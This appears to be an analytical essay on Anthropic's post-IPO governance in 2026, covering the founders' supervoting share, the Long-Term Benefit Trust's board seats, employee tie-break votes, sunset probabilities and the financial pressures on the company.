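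The seven co-founders are Dario Amodei, Anthropic's president Daniela Amodei, Christopher Olah, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Tom Brown and Sam McCandlish. Ben Mann is not among them, though Anthropic says it is still fair to call him a co-founder (Dina, 2026, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*). According to *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026), nobody can outvote the seven.

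The founders would have had far less power without the special share. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* points out that they had split their holdings fairly evenly, so each had only a modest stake. Lichtenberg reports that each owns about 240 million Class A shares, and that 846.8 million shares make up about 5% of the company. Each founder therefore owns about 1.4%, and all seven together own about 10%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO* (2026) gave a slightly higher figure of 2% for Dario Amodei in August.

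Anthropic priced the shares in its listing at $83 on November 18, and existing holders were to sell about 24 million of them (Anthropic, 2026). The underwriters, the banks that ran the sale, then used their option to buy more. This brought the total to 1.127 billion shares, worth about $93.5 billion, as Anthropic (2026) announced two days later. Counting the founders' and the public's shares together, that is well under a fifth of the company.

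### The trust and the board

The trust chooses four of the board's seven directors, and the founders' votes decide the other three. Before the listing, investors with preferred shares had elected one of those three, Yasmin Razavi of the venture capital firm Spark Capital, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by loops (2026). The listing therefore moved control of that seat from the investors to the founders and left the trust's share of the board unchanged.

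The trust has five trustees when full, but in October 2026 it had four: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; the national security expert Richard Fontaine; the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. They hold no shares in Anthropic, as Anthropic (2026) stressed when announcing Bernanke's appointment.

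*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes from the prospectus that trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. They cannot order anyone to delay a model. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), which carries a Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust as opaque but able to stop company decisions. The two accounts are compatible if the trust acts through its directors. Under the earlier rules, Anthropic had to tell the trust in advance about certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, and loops presumes this was so that the trust's directors could prevent them.

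The trust's directors were not quite a majority of the board in the months before the listing. loops reports that Jay Kreps, one of the trust's four directors, resigned in May, which left three trust directors and three others. The seat was still vacant in late October. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, asked himself whether the trust really elected a majority and answered "Kinda". The chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie, so he would have decided any question that split the board along these lines.

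### Who can overrule the trust

Critics have long suspected that shareholders have the final say over the trust. AI Lab Watch, a site that monitors AI companies, argued in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish it, and that Anthropic had published too little to show otherwise. Fortune (June 2026) described a Harvard law paper that called Anthropic's design better than OpenAI's, partly because a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the trust. The paper treated this power, which AI Lab Watch saw as a weakness, as a safeguard against trustees who go wrong.

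Anthropic's charter contained no power to dissolve the trust. In *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, AI Lab Watch read an earlier version as making Class T stock permanent unless the trust itself chose to convert it. According to loops, the September 2026 version also required supermajorities of several other classes. The same writer inferred that any power to dissolve the trust must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

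With their new votes, the founders hold 50.1% of the general vote, which is short of a supermajority but enough to stop investors from reaching one. If a supermajority can still end the trust, neither the founders nor the investors can do it alone. The founders would also struggle to remove the trust's rights by amending the charter. Under Delaware law, the board must propose an amendment, and a class of shares votes separately on any change that harms its special rights. The trust could block the change at either stage because it elects most of the board and holds the only Class T share.

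The trust has less control over one board seat. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by TechCrunch, says that one of the trust's four directors is a "designated" director. When the trust nominates someone for that seat, or tries to remove the director without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and send the decision to a vote of employees. Employees can therefore reject the trust's nominee or keep a director it wants to remove, but only if the committee refers the decision to them. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had described the employees' shares as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues.

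A single seat matters because the founders' three directors need only one more for a majority. This is probably why Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. Daniela Amodei, a founder, sits on the nominating committee. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors on that committee, but KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power over the board makes it a "controlled company". The trust's majority therefore allows a founder to help decide which of the trust's choices go to a staff vote.

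If the trustees lost confidence in Dario Amodei and all board seats were filled, their four directors could dismiss him by four votes to three. The founders' 50.1% would not help him, because it does not extend to the trust's directors. But if the designated director sided with him, the dismissal would fail by the same margin. The trust could try to replace that director, but the committee could object, and the employees would then decide.

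This is close to what happened at OpenAI in November 2023, except that Anthropic's staff could vote, whereas OpenAI's staff threatened to resign. A vote is calmer, and employees could keep a director without endangering the company. But the executives decide who works at Anthropic, and a bitter dispute would lower the price of the shares employees hold. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, asks who gets to say no when money and safety conflict. In a serious dispute with the founders, it may well be the company's several thousand employees, whom the founders' managers hired.

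### When founders leave

Lichtenberg gives the rules for the founders' share. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote it, its votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. A founder can give away 98% of his or her ordinary shares and still have a say. The founders' share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. Unlike the sunset that Bebchuk and Kastiel recommend, this rule sets no end date, so three healthy founders could keep control for 40 years.

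A simple calculation shows how much longer a group can last than one person. Suppose each founder independently has a 5% chance of leaving in any year and nobody replaces those who go. After t years the chance that a given founder remains is s = 0.95^t. The chance that fewer than three of the seven remain is:

(1 − s)⁷ + 7s(1 − s)⁶ + 21s²(1 − s)⁵

The three terms are the chances that none, one and two are left.

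| Years from now | A single founder has left | Fewer than three of seven remain |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 1% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% |
| 20 | 64% | 51% |
| 30 | 79% | 83% |

Spreading control among seven people makes it much more durable for the first decade. The advantage is small after 20 years and has reversed by 30, because keeping the share requires three survivors rather than one.

The figures depend heavily on the departure rate and on whether the founders leave independently. At 12% a year, the typical rate for chief executives of large companies, the chance of a sunset within ten years is about 70%. The founders may also leave together. Several of them left OpenAI as a group in 2020, and two are brother and sister. If all seven always left together, the chance of a sunset within ten years at the 5% rate would be 40%, the same as the chance that a single founder leaves. If 5% is about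 right, the real figure is probably between 10% and 40%.

Control also becomes more concentrated as founders leave. Directing the share takes four founders when there are seven, but only two when three remain. In the last years before a sunset, two people might hold a majority of the general vote at one of the world's most valuable companies while owning perhaps a tiny fraction of its stock.

If six founders remain and split three against three over whether safety should come before growth, their votes follow those of the Class A holders, most of whom presumably bought the stock to make money. The rule avoids deadlock, but it lets investors decide just when the founders' disposition is in doubt. This matters less because directors and executives, not shareholders, decide when to release a model.

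### Seven founders compared with one

Shared control offers some protection against the problem at Meta. Suppose each founder has a 20% chance of losing their safety disposition within ten years. If one founder controls the company, there is a 20% chance that the person in control becomes indifferent to safety. If seven founders share control and change independently, the chance that a majority (at least four) have changed is about 3%.

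But the seven founders hear the same arguments, run the same company and worry about the same rivals, so their dispositions are likely to change together. All of them were at Anthropic when it withdrew its unconditional commitment to pause. Whether they had become less disposed to put safety first or were responding reasonably to competition, the decision seems to have been collective, and none of them publicly disagreed with it.

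The founders' wealth should also change how they weigh a delay. A delay that lowered the share price by 1% would cost each founder about $200 million at the offer price. According to Lichtenberg, each has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity. After that donation, the same delay would cost the founder about $40 million. In Bebchuk and Kastiel's theory, a small stake is dangerous because the founder bears little of the harm that bad decisions do to shareholders. But for anyone who wants founders to put safety before profit, a small stake is partly an advantage, because it makes a costly delay easier to choose. For the same reason, the delay is weaker evidence of how much the founder cares about safety.

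### After the sunset

Once the founders' share is gone, the board will divide into three groups of similar size, and each director will serve for three years, KSL reports. Most large American companies have instead moved to electing every director annually. A staggered board slows a hostile buyer because, with seven seats in groups of two, two and three, no one can win a majority at a single annual meeting.

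The trust's share has no expiry date, so the trust would still choose four directors. Mowshowitz thinks the trust would run the company at that point, but that it "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Its four members fit that description. They know a lot about charities, security, banking crises and physics, and any of them may care about AI risk, but none made a career of studying it.

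What happens then depends on how the trustees choose their successors. In the earlier example of a board that chose its own successors, a safety disposition lasted much longer when there was no financial pressure. The trustees own no shares, so they are closer to that case than OpenAI's directors were. But they are less likely than the founders to have strong convictions to pass on.

Anthropic also planned for the loss of the trust's share. Even if someone with no commitment to the mission acquired it, the directors would have to follow the provisions on the company's public purpose, according to KSL. But those provisions would rarely force them to sacrifice profit.

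### Pressure that votes do not remove

Supporters of the structure say it lets Anthropic resist investors who want faster growth. The prospectus calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The delay to pretraining in November gives the argument some support, because an ordinary company that put off its next product days after taking investors' money would at least have had to worry about the next election of directors.

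However, suppliers and lenders can influence Anthropic without votes. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026) report in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* that the filing discloses $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. Rijo (2026) found in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Founders could miss those targets even if they cannot be outvoted. The notes in Rijo's title help Anthropic pay rent on chips, and their interest compounds.

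The same business partners are also shareholders. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Google bought about $10 billion of stock alongside the listing and the chip company Broadcom about $1 billion. Anthropic limits its partners' formal influence. They mostly hold non-voting shares, and Amazon has accepted a 12% cap on its stake. But these partners are still the "superstakeholders" that writers on amoral drift worry about.

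Zinner reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion, after costs, from the listing and the private sale of shares. With that much cash, it can withstand delays that would have been dangerous a year earlier. The leases will use up the money, and the founders' resolve will be easier to judge when they have to choose between a delay and a lease payment.

### Whether the structure is itself a signal

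Taking 50.1% of the votes is weak evidence that the founders care about safety, because founders who wanted power or disliked criticism would ask for the votes too, as would those who wanted to protect a mission. If 90% of safety-minded founders in their position would have done it, and 80% of indifferent ones, the probability that these founders are safety-minded rises only from 0.3 to 0.27/(0.27 + 0.56), or about 0.33.

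The founders' votes also probably cost them little. If investors had disliked the structure enough to value the company 5% lower, the loss would have been about $70 billion. The founders, with a tenth of the shares, would have borne about $7 billion of that, and other shareholders the rest. There was no obvious sign of such a reaction. Zinner reports that the shares closed at $88.91 on their second day, above the offer price.

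Leaving the trust with four seats is better evidence. Founders who only wanted power would have preferred to elect the whole board. But Anthropic created the trust years earlier, when it was a much smaller company, and had praised it often. Abolishing it just before the listing would have been embarrassing and would have needed the trust's agreement, at least under the charter. In Quek's terms, the founders had already tied their hands. The trust's survival is therefore stronger evidence of what they wanted when they set it up than of what they want now.

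The 80% pledge is the founders' most expensive promise, costing each of them about $16 billion at the offer price. A greedy founder would be unlikely to make and keep it. The pledge therefore signals generosity, but a generous founder could still be reckless about technology.

In September Anthropic asked its existing shareholders to approve the founders' new voting power, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Those who agreed also gave up influence over the company. Some may have wanted the founders to be free to put safety first. Others may have thought that founders with a record of rapid growth were worth keeping happy, or that a refusal would delay a very profitable listing. The investors who bought shares in November knew they would have little say, and may have accepted that for the same mix of reasons.

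The trust's own choices would be more informative than any of this, because it is clear who made them. In late October it had one vacancy among its trustees and another among its directors. If it fills them with people who have worked on AI risk and been willing to criticize Anthropic, as the OpenAI Foundation did with Paul Christiano, outsiders will learn something about how the company might behave once the founders have gone. If it chooses distinguished generalists again for both, Mowshowitz's description will look accurate.
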